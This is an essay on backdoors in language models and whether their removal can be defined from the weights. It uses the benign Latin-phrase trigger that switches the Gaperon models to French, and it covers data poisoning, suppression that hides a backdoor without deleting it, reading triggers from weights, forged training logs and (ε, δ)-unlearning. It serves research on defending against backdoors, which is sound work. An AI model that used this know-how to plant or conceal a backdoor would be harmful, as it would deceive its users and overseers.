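# Whether backdoor removal can be defined in a model's weights

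## What a backdoor is and what "removed" might mean

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other input, the model behaves as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, called data poisoning, or by altering the model directly. The attack dates from 2017, when researchers trained image classifiers to give a chosen label to any picture with a small patch added. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field's vocabulary, notes that some researchers use "trojan" for much the same thing.

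Researchers have published many methods for removing backdoors, but they use "removed" in different senses. Some use it to describe how the model was produced, others what is inside it, and others only what it does. It is unclear which of these claims can be made about the model's weights alone, without training records or test results.

### Weights and how training sets them

The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. For a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of open French-English models. The middle-sized one, Gaperon-8B, has about 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The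 weights are arranged in large matrices, and the network multiplies its intermediate results, called activations, by one matrix after another. The architecture specifies which matrix multiplies what, and together with the weights it determines what the model computes.

Training sets the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of passages and computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. The usual loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token: about 0.69 if p was 0.5, and about 0.11 if p was 0.9. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and moves every weight a little the other way:

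new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient on this batch)

Practical optimizers rescale the gradient and average it over recent steps, but they still add one update to the weights at each step. Gaperon-8B was trained this way on 4 trillion tokens. The final weights are the running total of all those updates.

Pre-training is the long first phase of training, on general text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, replacing a frozen matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin learned matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, matching the size of the activations in Gaperon-8B, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns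 and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Such a pair, or the set of pairs for a whole network, is called a LoRA adapter. Its owner can distribute it as a separate file or add it permanently to the original weights.

### The backdoor as a gap between two probabilities

The example from here on is a harmless backdoor that Godey and colleagues planted in the Gaperon models so that others could study it. They inserted a fixed sequence of three Latin words into English passages and followed it with a continuation in French. They scattered 25,600 such samples through the pre-training text, and each appeared once. A gradient step on one of these samples raises the probability of French after the Latin phrase. In the rest of the training text, English nearly always follows English, which keeps the model in English elsewhere. The trained model should therefore continue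 English text in English unless the three words appear, in which case it should switch to French.

Real attackers have worse aims than switching a model's language. The planted behaviors in the literature include insults, refusals of legitimate requests, and insecure code. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for studying a language switch instead. Planting a harmful behavior can damage a model well beyond the triggered cases, and harmfulness is hard to measure precisely, whereas it is easy to measure whether a model favors French or English. The paper's measure is the model's average score for a set of typical French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones, which gives a degree and not just a yes or no.

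Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, supply a definition that fits the case. Write x for an English passage, k for the Latin phrase, and x + k for the passage with the phrase inserted. The model has a backdoor if

Pr[French continuation | x + k] ≫ Pr[French continuation | x]

and it behaves normally when k is absent. With invented numbers, the left side might be 0.98 and the right side 0.001. It is the gap that counts. A model that answers everything in French has no backdoor in this sense, however annoying it is, and neither does a model that continues French text in French.

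Whoever uses the definition has to choose which passages x count and how large a gap is too large, since ≫ means "much greater than" without specifying a number. The definition also concerns one phrase at a time, so a single phrase can show that a model has a backdoor, but showing that it has none requires a small gap for every phrase. Godey and colleagues planted another Latin phrase that switches the output to German, and a repair that fixes the French phrase does not guarantee that the German one is fixed. Li and Kim aim to break the link for a trigger the defender does not know, which is harder.

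The usual measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. For the Latin phrase, a tester might add it to 1,000 English passages, let the model continue each one, and count the French continuations. If there are 980, the ASR is 98%. This estimates the left side of the inequality, averaged over the test passages. To estimate the right side, the tester runs the same passages without the phrase, because an ASR of 98% is weak evidence of a backdoor if the model often continues in French without it.

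### Three things that "removed" can claim

Suppose that somebody has worked on the Latin-phrase model and now reports that the backdoor is gone.

They may mean that the poisoned data left no influence on the model, which is a claim about the model's history. The nearest established idea is machine unlearning, which the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines as selectively removing the influence of specific training data points from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the 25,600 poisoned samples. For Gaperon-8B, this would take about 164,000 GPU-hours. Because such retraining is so demanding, most unlearning researchers look for methods that need less compute.

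They may mean instead that the part of the network that implements the switch is gone, which is a claim about structure. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) takes this approach. The method averages the model's activations over triggered texts and over ordinary texts, and uses the difference to derive a direction associated with the backdoor. It then edits the weights to remove that direction while trying to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests. Li and Kim also target structure by neutralizing the components they find most suspicious, though they lightly fine-tune the model afterward to restore fluency.

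Or they may mean only that the phrase no longer makes the model respond in French. This is a claim about behavior, and most experiments measure removal in this sense. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for instance, tracks the progress of removal by the remaining attack success rate.

One of these three claims can be true while another is false. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on English passages that contain the Latin phrase and continue in English. If this works, the behavior claim is true, at least for passages like the ones tested. The history claim is false, because the repair started from weights that the poisoned samples had helped to set. The structure claim could be true or false.

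To see how the structure could survive, suppose one unit near the end of the network receives a score s that is high when the phrase has just appeared. The unit outputs s + b if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, where b is a weight. Fine-tuning can push b so low that the unit always outputs zero, and the French stops. The earlier layers still compute s exactly as before, and raising b would restore the signal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this kind of suppression in small networks and recommends testing separately how large an output is and whether the information behind it survives.

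Conversely, a model with no poisoned samples in its training history might still lean slightly towards French after a Latin phrase, perhaps because French legal texts on the web are full of Latin maxims. Whether this counts as a remaining backdoor depends on how strong the tendency is and what threshold is used. Structurally, removing the part of the model that reacts to the phrase stops the switch to French only if no other part does the same thing. Even then, the remaining weights keep whatever the French halves of the poisoned samples added to the model's ordinary French.

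All three claims hold at once in one case, when an attacker installed the backdoor entirely through a LoRA adapter on a clean base model and the adapter is still a separate file. Deleting that file restores W₀ exactly. If the attacker added the adapter's update BA to W₀ and shared only the sum, anyone without a copy of the base model or the adapter still faces the general problem.

The meaning of "removed" matters to someone repairing a model because it determines whether they need to retrain it, cut something out, or change its outputs. It also matters to someone certifying the repair, who often receives only the finished weights. They cannot honestly sign a claim if the weights don't determine whether it is true, or if nobody can check it from the weights.

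### Three senses of "defined in weights"

"Defined in the weights" can mean that the weights determine whether the backdoor has been removed, that some part of the weights contains the backdoor, or that an inspector can tell whether it has been removed by examining the weights.

An answer is *fixed by the weights* if it must be the same for any two models with the same architecture and exactly the same weights. Answers about behavior are fixed in this way, because once somebody has named the test passages, the phrase and the way of drawing continuations, the true probability of French is a function of the weights. Answers about training history may not be. Nothing obvious rules out two training runs, one with the Latin samples and one without, arriving at the same weights. Then "the poisoned data had no influence" would be true of one file and false of its exact copy. Unlearning theorists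 have made this worry precise with forging, which replaces batches in a training record with other data that give nearly the same weight updates.

A backdoor is *located in the weights* if some limited part of them holds it, so that changing that part ends the switch to French without affecting the model's other abilities. This is a stronger condition than being determined by the weights. The heights of the people in a room determine their average height, but the average is not located in any one person, and a backdoor could be spread through a network in a similar way. Networks also seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so even a well-defined part may have other functions.

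An answer is *readable from the weights* if an inspector who holds them can work it out. This depends on the inspector and what they have, so the same file can be readable to one inspector but not another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) considers an auditor who has the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions for comparison, but may not run the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the base weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and looks for tokens where the effect is unusually strong compared with the clean versions. Other auditors may run the model as much as they like but have no base model.

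Reading a trigger from the weights is also different from locating the backdoor. Khilar describes the pattern the method detects as a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. A trace in one part of the weights might reveal the trigger phrase while the mechanism that acts on it is elsewhere.

The Latin phrase shows how a model's weights can determine an answer that is still infeasible to find. Suppose an inspector has Gaperon-8B's weights, suspects a trigger, and knows only that it is nine tokens long, the length of the three-word Latin phrase after tokenization. The weights determine whether any nine-token string makes the model switch from English to French on a given set of passages. In principle, the inspector could find out by trying every string.

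But with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are 128,256⁹ nine-token strings, or about 9 × 10⁴⁵. Trying them all at a billion per second would take around 3 × 10²⁹ years, while the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. Similarly, a large product of two primes completely determines its factors, but finding them can still be infeasible in practice.

This arithmetic rules out only the crudest search. Khilar's ranking of tokens is one attempt at a shortcut, and other methods run the model and adjust the input step by step towards something suspicious. Whether a shortcut always exists is a separate and harder question. The search is difficult because the inspector does not know the three words. Somebody who knows them can paste them after an English sentence and see the French within seconds.

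## The argument that weights do not record which data trained them

A model's history can be determined from its weights only if different histories never produce the same weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that different histories can produce the same weights, and that this undermines a common definition of unlearning. They were concerned with privacy. European law gives people a right to be forgotten, and models can memorize their training data, so a company that deletes someone's records may also have to remove the effect of those records on its models.

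Researchers call retraining from scratch exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning edits the trained weights to bring them close to those that retraining would have produced. One such method, amnesiac machine learning, stores the update that each batch caused during training and later subtracts the updates of the batches that held the unwanted records. This takes little compute, but it does not correct later updates, which would also have been different without those batches. Researchers who propose such shortcuts therefore need a standard for success, and several compare the edited weights with those of a retrained model.

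### A model that is both unlearned and not

Thudi and colleagues attack a definition under which a model has unlearned a data point if training without the point could have produced its weights. Their second premise is that training can sometimes reach the same weights with or without the point. Suppose an owner trains a model on the point and gets such weights. By the definition, the model has unlearned the point even though its weights have not changed since training, so the owner could answer a deletion request by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the definition contradicts itself, because the same model is both unlearned and not unlearned.

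Suppose two customers send a company identical records and one of them later asks for deletion. The company could reply that the other customer's copy would have produced the same model, and many people might accept that. They would be less happy if the company searched for different data that had the same effect as the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

"Contradiction" is a slightly strong word for the result, because training with the point can produce weights that training without it could also have produced. But this makes "could have been produced without the point" a weak definition of removal, since a model can meet it before anybody has removed anything. Once somebody has specified the architecture, the starting weights and the training rule, the weights determine whether training without the point could have produced them. If the second premise holds, they do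 not determine whether the point was actually used.

The simple form of the argument is about single models. Some unlearning researchers use a stricter definition, which compares the distribution of weights that a procedure produces with the distribution that retraining produces.

### Forging a training log

The second premise needs support, and Thudi and colleagues get it from training logs. A training log lists the weights before each step (a checkpoint) and the batch that the step used. A verifier, such as a regulator, can load each checkpoint, redo the step with the listed batch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding on different hardware causes small discrepancies, so the verifier allows a tolerance ε. Write g(w, x) for the weights that one step produces from weights w and batch x. A log is valid if, at every step i,

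distance between wᵢ₊₁ and g(wᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ ε

A model with a single weight w shows how somebody could forge such a log. It predicts y = wx, and its loss on a point (x, y) is (wx − y)², so the gradient is 2x(wx − y). Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and uses the point (1, 2) twice.

| Step | Weight before | Point really used | Replacement point | Gradient of either point | Weight after |
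|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | −4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (1, 2) | (2, 1.6) | −3.2 | 0.72 |

At the first step, the real point has gradient 2 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −4 and the replacement has 2 × 2 × (0 − 1) = −4. That replacement fails at the second step, where its gradient is −0.8, so the forger needs a new one. If somebody asks the owner to delete (1, 2), the owner can swap in the two replacements and provide a log that does not contain (1, 2). Every step passes the check exactly, with ε = 0, and the final weight is still 0.72.

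A forging map takes any exact log from a dataset D, keeps all the checkpoints, and replaces the batches with batches from another dataset D′ so that the new log is valid within ε. If such a map exists, D′ forges D. If maps exist in both directions, the two datasets are forgeable. Thudi and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that if D and D′ are forgeable with ε = 0, then training on D can reach exactly the same set of weights as training on D′, given the same starting weights and update rule. A forging map leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so any weights that appear in a log from D also appear in a log from D′, and the reverse map gives the other direction.

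When D′ is D without the unwanted point, Lemma 1 is the second premise in its strictest form. But the lemma applies only to datasets that are exactly forgeable, and somebody still has to show that such datasets exist for neural networks.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2 of Thudi and colleagues addresses existence, though with a tolerance. It covers any training rule that averages over a batch, which includes ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step-by-step training described earlier without the optimizer's refinements. Draw D and D′ independently from the same source of data. Then D′ forges D within a tolerance of 2ε with probability at least

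[(1 − s)(1 − sⁿ)]^(mα), where s = σ²/(bε²)

Here b is the batch size, n is the number of batches in D′, m is the number of steps in the longest log, and α is the number of different logs that the map must handle. σ² measures how much the updated weights vary from one data point to another, summed over all weights and taken at the checkpoint where this sum is largest.

The proof uses the fact that the update from a large batch of b random points is close to the mean update, with a spread that shrinks as b grows. If the real batch and a substitute both give updates within ε of the mean, those updates are within 2ε of each other.

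The bound is weak unless s is tiny. If s = 0.01, each real update has at least a 99% chance of lying near the mean, and the sⁿ term is negligible. But for one log of 100 steps the bound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for two logs it is 0.13. Raising the bound for one log to 0.99 requires s = 0.0001, which means batches 100 times as large at the same tolerance. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

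Even s = 0.01 gives the forger a wide tolerance, since ε is then ten times the typical distance between a batch's update and the mean update. Nearly any batch from the same source would pass, so the forger need not search for one. Thudi and colleagues compare forging in this sense to "having a very average training run".

Thudi and colleagues derive an existence result from Theorem 2. If an adversary may choose the batch size and draw new data indefinitely, then for any tolerance ε above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset can forge. They conclude in Corollary 2 that unlearning for batch SGD "is not well-defined over the logs (and thus the models)" of finite datasets. The corollary needs only one such forgeable dataset for each tolerance, since a definition that fails for some datasets is not well-defined. It does not show that any particular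 model could have been trained on different data, and Thudi and colleagues add that they have not shown what the forgeable datasets look like. The corollary also assumes that the verifier cannot insist on ε = 0.

### A close match at every step is weaker than identical weights

A forged log with a nonzero tolerance does not establish that training on D′ would have ended in the same place. The verifier starts each check from the recorded checkpoint, so errors do not add up as they would if someone trained on the substitute batches from beginning to end.

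How much a small gradient mismatch matters depends on the model. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that for well-behaved convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones) and small enough steps, replacing a data point with one whose gradient nearly matches moves the final weights by less than the original mismatch. Neural networks have no such guarantee. The paper also constructs a loss with two valleys, where changing only the first of 20 training points, from −0.5 to 0.2, makes training end at a weight of 2 instead of −2. In real networks, much smaller mismatches can matter. Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reports that differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by the order in which the computer added numbers, made training runs diverge within five passes through the data.

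If the starting weights and everything else about a training run are held fixed, each training text leads to one weight file. There are vastly more possible texts than possible files, so some different texts must lead to exactly the same file. If each of Gaperon-8B's 8 billion weights takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 128 billion possible files. Specifying each of its 4 trillion training tokens takes about 17 bits, so there are around 2 to the power of 68 trillion possible texts of that length.

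So the weights do not, in general, determine the training data. But the counting argument does not show which texts produce the same weights, or whether those texts look like anything a person would train on. It also does not show that a run without the Latin-phrase samples could have ended in the actual weights of Gaperon-8B.

### The 2021 experiment and the hardware test

Thudi and colleagues also tested forging on LeNet5, a small image classifier with 61,706 weights, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They picked training steps whose batch contained a chosen image, drew many random batches from the rest of the data, and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and recorded weights was around 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials. Larger batches reduced the error a lot, as the theorem predicts, while swapping individual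 images afterward reduced it only slightly. When the forger could draw on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They presented these as initial results and left language models to future work.

For a large model, random search could take more computation than the retraining it was meant to avoid. Each forged step requires one gradient computation per candidate batch. The 25,600 Latin-phrase samples each occurred once, so if they all fell in different batches and the forger tried 400 candidates for each, the search would require about 10 million batch gradients. If a batch held a million tokens, the original training run would have needed only 4 million.

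Whether 10⁻⁶ is small depends on the deviation a verifier would see from an honest owner. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four networks with between 1,601 and about 5.7 million weights, recomputed the logged steps ten times, and recorded the largest deviation. The deviations were not zero because graphics processors choose the order of some additions at run time, and the order affects rounding. For LeNet5 on MNIST in ordinary 32-bit precision, they were about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and about 10⁻⁷ on a different type. The errors in the 2021 forgeries were 10 to 100 times larger, too large to pass as noise.

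Suliman and colleagues then ran the published attacks on their own logs. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest hardware noise in two of the three number formats tested, and about 100 times larger in the third, bfloat16, which stores numbers more coarsely. Replacing a single example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same, which makes the overall difference smaller. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. In other settings it ranged from 10 times to nearly 100,000 times the noise.

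Most of this variation came from how well the model already handled the example. An example with a low loss has a small gradient, so another example with a small gradient can easily replace it. Early in training, gradients are large and good substitutes are scarce. To erase an example from the log, a forger has to find a good substitute at every step where it appeared, so a few early steps can make the forgery detectable.

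This favors the verifier if the verifier knows the right tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier whose processor shows noise of 10⁻⁸ and an honest owner who trained on a different type of processor. The owner's log could be off by as much as 10⁻⁶, in which case the verifier would wrongly reject it. Raising the tolerance avoids this but lets more forgeries through.

### Exact forging

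A stricter verifier could demand exactly equal weights. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the paper behind that part of the thesis, Baluta and colleagues ask when a forger can meet this demand. Given one recorded checkpoint, the forger must find a different batch from the same training set that produces exactly the same next weights.

This comes down to a single matrix equation. Let each column of a matrix G be the gradient of one training example at that checkpoint. Let z be a list with one entry per example: 1 if the example is only in the real batch, −1 if it is only in the forged batch, and 0 otherwise. The two batches give the same update exactly when

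Gz = 0

In the one-weight model at w = 0, the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have the column −4, so z = (1, −1) solves the equation. LeNet5 has 61,706 weights, so a single z has to make 61,706 sums equal zero at once.

Baluta's test avoids searching through every possible z. It stores the gradients as fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers, and uses only the last binary digit of each, which shows whether the number is odd or even. Any z that solves Gz = 0 exactly also solves this odd-even version. If every solution to the odd-even version has only even entries, then every entry of z must be 0, because the other possible values, 1 and −1, are odd. The forged batch is then identical to the real one.

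At 26 bits of precision, the test ruled out forging at all 25 LeNet5 checkpoints that Baluta examined, and at 25 checkpoints of a small ResNet and 5 of a small VGG (two other image classifiers). It averaged about 21 minutes per checkpoint for networks with millions of weights. Earlier researchers had judged forging possible in the same experimental setups because they accepted approximate matches.

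Baluta defines exact forging only for fixed-point numbers, because floating-point addition, which training normally uses, can give different totals when the order changes. The test can succeed only if the network has at least as many weights as there are training examples. LeNet5 barely meets this condition, with 61,706 weights for 60,000 images. The result also assumes that the forger uses only examples from the original training set.

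Suliman and colleagues drop that last restriction and let the forger invent data. For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, they prove that two different single examples with ordinary class labels never give the same gradient. Different batches, however, can have the same average gradient. Suppose we add a bias b to the one-weight model, so that it predicts wx + b. At w = 0 and b = 0, the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) still give the same gradient for w, but their gradients for b are −4 and −2, so the forgery fails. Yet the batches {(1, 2), (3, 2)} and {(0, 2), (4, 2)} both have average gradients of −8 for w and −4 for b.

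In a larger network, the forger can look for input changes that leave the first layer's output unchanged and cancel out across the batch. These conditions form a set of linear equations, which has infinitely many solutions whenever there are more adjustable numbers in the batch than equations. For 784-pixel images and a first hidden layer of 100 units, this happens at batch sizes of 115 or more. However, the resulting images may not have valid pixel values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find solutions that do, and they conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible.

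Dixit and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. For the one-weight model at w = 0, the points that give exactly the same gradient as (1, 2) are those with xy = 2, which form a curve with no area. Adding a bias leaves only the original point. If the forger only has to match the gradient within ε, the usable region has some volume. For linear regression with d input numbers, they prove a bound on its share of the space that shrinks in proportion to εᵈ once ε is small. With ten inputs, halving ε cuts this bound by a factor of about 1,000. They prove similar but looser bounds for smooth losses in general and for batches.

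This is consistent with Theorem 2, which fixes the tolerance and lets the batch grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues fix the batch and let the tolerance shrink. It also does not stop a forger who solves the equations deliberately. Dixit and colleagues argue that data made this way would look unusual, so an auditor could catch it with statistical tests on the logged batches.

### A verifier who has only the final weights

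These objections make a good case that someone with a complete, trustworthy training log can detect today's forgeries. But they all rely on the log, which someone who has downloaded a finished model doesn't have. Suliman and colleagues recompute the logged steps, Baluta needs the gradients at the logged checkpoints, and the statistical tests need the logged batches.

Without the log, the forger does not have to match the recorded checkpoints. In the one-weight model, a single step from w = 0 on the point (1, 3.6) has gradient −7.2 and leads to 0.72. This history never passes through 0.4, so a proof that nobody can forge the step from 0.4 to 0.72 would not rule it out. Baluta points out that in real networks, too, showing that one log is unforgeable does not rule out a different log that ends in the same weights.

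Suliman and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a second path exists for a normally trained network when every step must be honest. The known attacks that build a different path rely on gradients close to zero, and reordering the data seems unlikely to steer ordinary training to a chosen endpoint. Most models people train may therefore have only one plausible history.

Even if a model had exactly one plausible training history, so that its weights determined that history in principle, a person holding only the weights would still have to find it. The tests above check a history that the verifier already has and don't provide a way to recover one.

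Such a verifier can still collect evidence. Membership inference attacks estimate the probability that a model trained on a given example, often from how confident the model is about it, and researchers have used them to test approximate unlearning. An owner who disputes the estimate can produce a training log without the example, but the verifier would again have to determine whether the log is genuine.

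### Unlearning as a claim about the procedure

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the algorithm. In their view, a model has unlearned a record if its owner ran an algorithm that removes the record's influence and others can check that it was run. They compare this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. That guarantee is also a property of the algorithm that analyzes the data, and nobody can verify it by looking at one output.

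The conclusion is hard to avoid for a definition based only on whether training without the record could have produced the weights. This does not settle whether the conclusion also holds for backdoors.

Checking the procedure is difficult too. The owner's own log is not enough, because the owner has every checkpoint needed to forge it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the owner supplies a proof that a specified calculation took place. They warn that this is incomplete, since an owner could correctly run a calculation on forged data.

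Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, try to close this gap. In their scheme, the owner first commits to a dataset and a model by publishing a sealed fingerprint that cannot be changed later. After a deletion request, the owner retrains without the data and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the new model came from the reduced dataset without revealing the data or the weights. A committed table of bits switches off individual examples, features or classes in the training calculation.

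Wang and colleagues agree that a proof of correct training does not prevent forging, because the owner might still choose which examples go into each batch. They therefore select batches with a verifiable random function, whose output the owner can prove but cannot control. This makes it much harder to assemble a batch that imitates a deleted example. It does not help when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example with almost the same gradient, since any batch that includes the copy can be used for forging. For this case, the owner must also prove how similar the updates from the remaining examples are to the update from the deleted one, and the verifier flags those that are too close.

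Even a fully verified retraining may leave information about deleted data in the model. *Forget Unlearning*, a paper on data deletion, shows that when people delete their records because of what a published model reveals, the records in the database become dependent on one another. Suppose a model reveals something about one patient, and several relatives respond by withdrawing their own data. If the patient then asks for deletion too, a model retrained from scratch never sees the patient's record, but the relatives' absence can still give information about it. *Forget Unlearning* therefore defines deletion by a privacy guarantee that also covers the remaining records, and proposes an algorithm based on adding noise during training.

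## Definitions that compare distributions of trained models

The forging argument works against a definition based on whether clean data could have produced a given set of weights. The usual reply is to compare training procedures instead of single models. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the batches, so running the same program twice on the same data usually gives two different models. Each procedure therefore has a probability distribution over sets of weights, and two procedures can produce the same weights with very different probabilities.

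Suppose a one-weight model finishes training with its weight above 0.7 in 60% of the runs that use a certain record and in 20% of the runs that don't. A final weight of 0.72 could come from either kind of run, and the forging argument relies only on that possibility. But if an owner responds to a deletion request by doing nothing, the weight will be above 0.7 in 60% of the models they release, compared with 20% if they had retrained without the record. Because these distributions differ, doing nothing doesn't count as unlearning, even though retraining could have produced some of the models it leaves in place.

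### From equal distributions to (ε, δ)-unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues proposed an early definition of this kind in *Making AI Forget You* (2019), after the UK Biobank, a medical database, told one of them that some participants had withdrawn their data. Their deletion operation takes the dataset, the trained model and the record to delete, and returns a model. The operation is valid if the returned model has exactly the same distribution as a model trained without the record.

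This kind of definition sometimes lets the owner keep a model unchanged after a deletion request. Ginart and colleagues worked with k-means clustering, which summarizes data by a few central points. One of their algorithms rounds those points to a coarse grid and saves its intermediate results. After a deletion request, it checks whether training without the record would have changed any rounded point, and retrains only if it would have. As in the forging argument, the owner often keeps the same model, but here the check keeps the distributions equal.

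For neural networks, the only known way to get exact equality is to retrain all or part of the model, so later researchers relaxed the requirement. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, limited the ratio between the two probabilities, with a small allowance for exceptions. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, used nearly the same condition under the name (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

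Pr[unlearned weights in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained weights in R] + δ

Pr[retrained weights in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned weights in R] + δ

With ε = δ = 0, the distributions are identical. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no kind of outcome can be more than 1.65 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, apart from the allowance δ.

Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which each training example affects only its own weight, which stays at zero if the example is absent. An approximate method might shrink that weight from 3 to 0.001, but anyone who sees 0.001 instead of 0 knows that the example was there. Guo and colleagues' own method for linear models makes a single large correction to the weights, and random noise added to the loss during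 the original training hides the small error that remains.

Sekhari and colleagues also pass the retrained model through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty deletion request. The algorithm can then add noise to both the unlearned and the retrained model, and the original training doesn't have to be random. They describe an earlier definition, of the kind the forging argument is aimed at, as a weaker model of unlearning.

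Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the edited weights and the distribution of weights trained without the data to be forgotten. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only if the distributions match. They were worried about suppression, where, for example, a digit classifier no longer outputs "9" but still holds information about it. They prove that the divergence for anything an attacker computes from the weights is no larger than the divergence for the weights themselves. Adding enough noise to the weights brings the divergence close to zero but also ruins the model, so their method has to balance forgetting against accuracy.

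### A single model has no ε

These definitions avoid the contradiction because they describe distributions of models, not single models. If a careful unlearning program and a careless one output the same file, the careful program can satisfy the definition while the careless one fails it, and nothing in the file distinguishes them. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of speaking about the information in a network's weights when there is only one set of weights and information is normally defined for random variables.

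So the reply supports much of the point, since it also makes unlearning a claim about the algorithm. Comparing distributions adds a way to grade that algorithm. A model's weights don't determine whether it meets the (ε, δ) standard.

Evaluating an unlearning algorithm by experiment requires training many models. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, did this for a competition in which 1,121 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some people's faces. The organizers trained many models on all the faces and applied the unlearning method to each, then trained the same number without the deleted faces. For each deleted face, they tried many simple rules for using a model's outputs to tell which group it came from, and estimated ε from the rule that did best. They compared outputs because distributions over whole sets of weights have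 too many dimensions to handle directly. A rule they didn't try might separate the groups better, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that ε is low.

For Gaperon-8B, a comparison with 100 models in each group would take about 33 million GPU-hours, which is impractical for checking one repair.

### What a test on the weights can detect

The definition does give a firm limit on what an inspector can learn. Suppose the inspector receives one model and wants to know whether its owner trained it on the Latin-phrase samples and then unlearned them, or never used them. Whatever test the inspector applies, there is some set R of weights on which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate α is the probability that a retrained model lands in R, and the true positive rate is the probability that an unlearned model does. Since the definition covers every set R,

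true positive rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models (α = 5%) catches at most 1.65 × 0.05 + 0.01, or about 9%, of unlearned models. If the inspector initially considered both histories equally likely, an alarm should raise the probability of unlearning to at most 65%. The limit holds even if the inspector has more computing power or a copy of the poisoned samples. Triantafillou and colleagues express the same result as a trade-off between the two error rates, an approach borrowed from work on differential privacy.

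The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 2 the same test could catch up to 38% of unlearned models, and at ε = 3 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The KL version can be loose too. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate successful forgetting with a case where less than 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence) remains. A divergence of 1 nat would still allow a test with 5% false positives to catch about 56% of the edited models.

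The same inequality guarantees something about a model's behavior as well as its training history, because it limits how often the backdoor survives unlearning. Let R be all sets of weights that answer the Latin phrase in French on at least half of some test passages. If only 0.1% of retrained models would do this, then at most 1.65 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.2%, of unlearned models would. Most of that 1.2% comes from δ.

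The guarantee is hard to get. Guo and colleagues prove theirs for linear models, and Sekhari and colleagues prove theirs for convex losses, but a language model's loss is not convex. Most faster methods for neural networks have no known ε. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they did not remove the effects of several types of poisoning.

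### The same weights can need different corrections

Many practical unlearning methods use only the trained model and the examples to forget. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this information is not enough for some learning methods, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different corrections.

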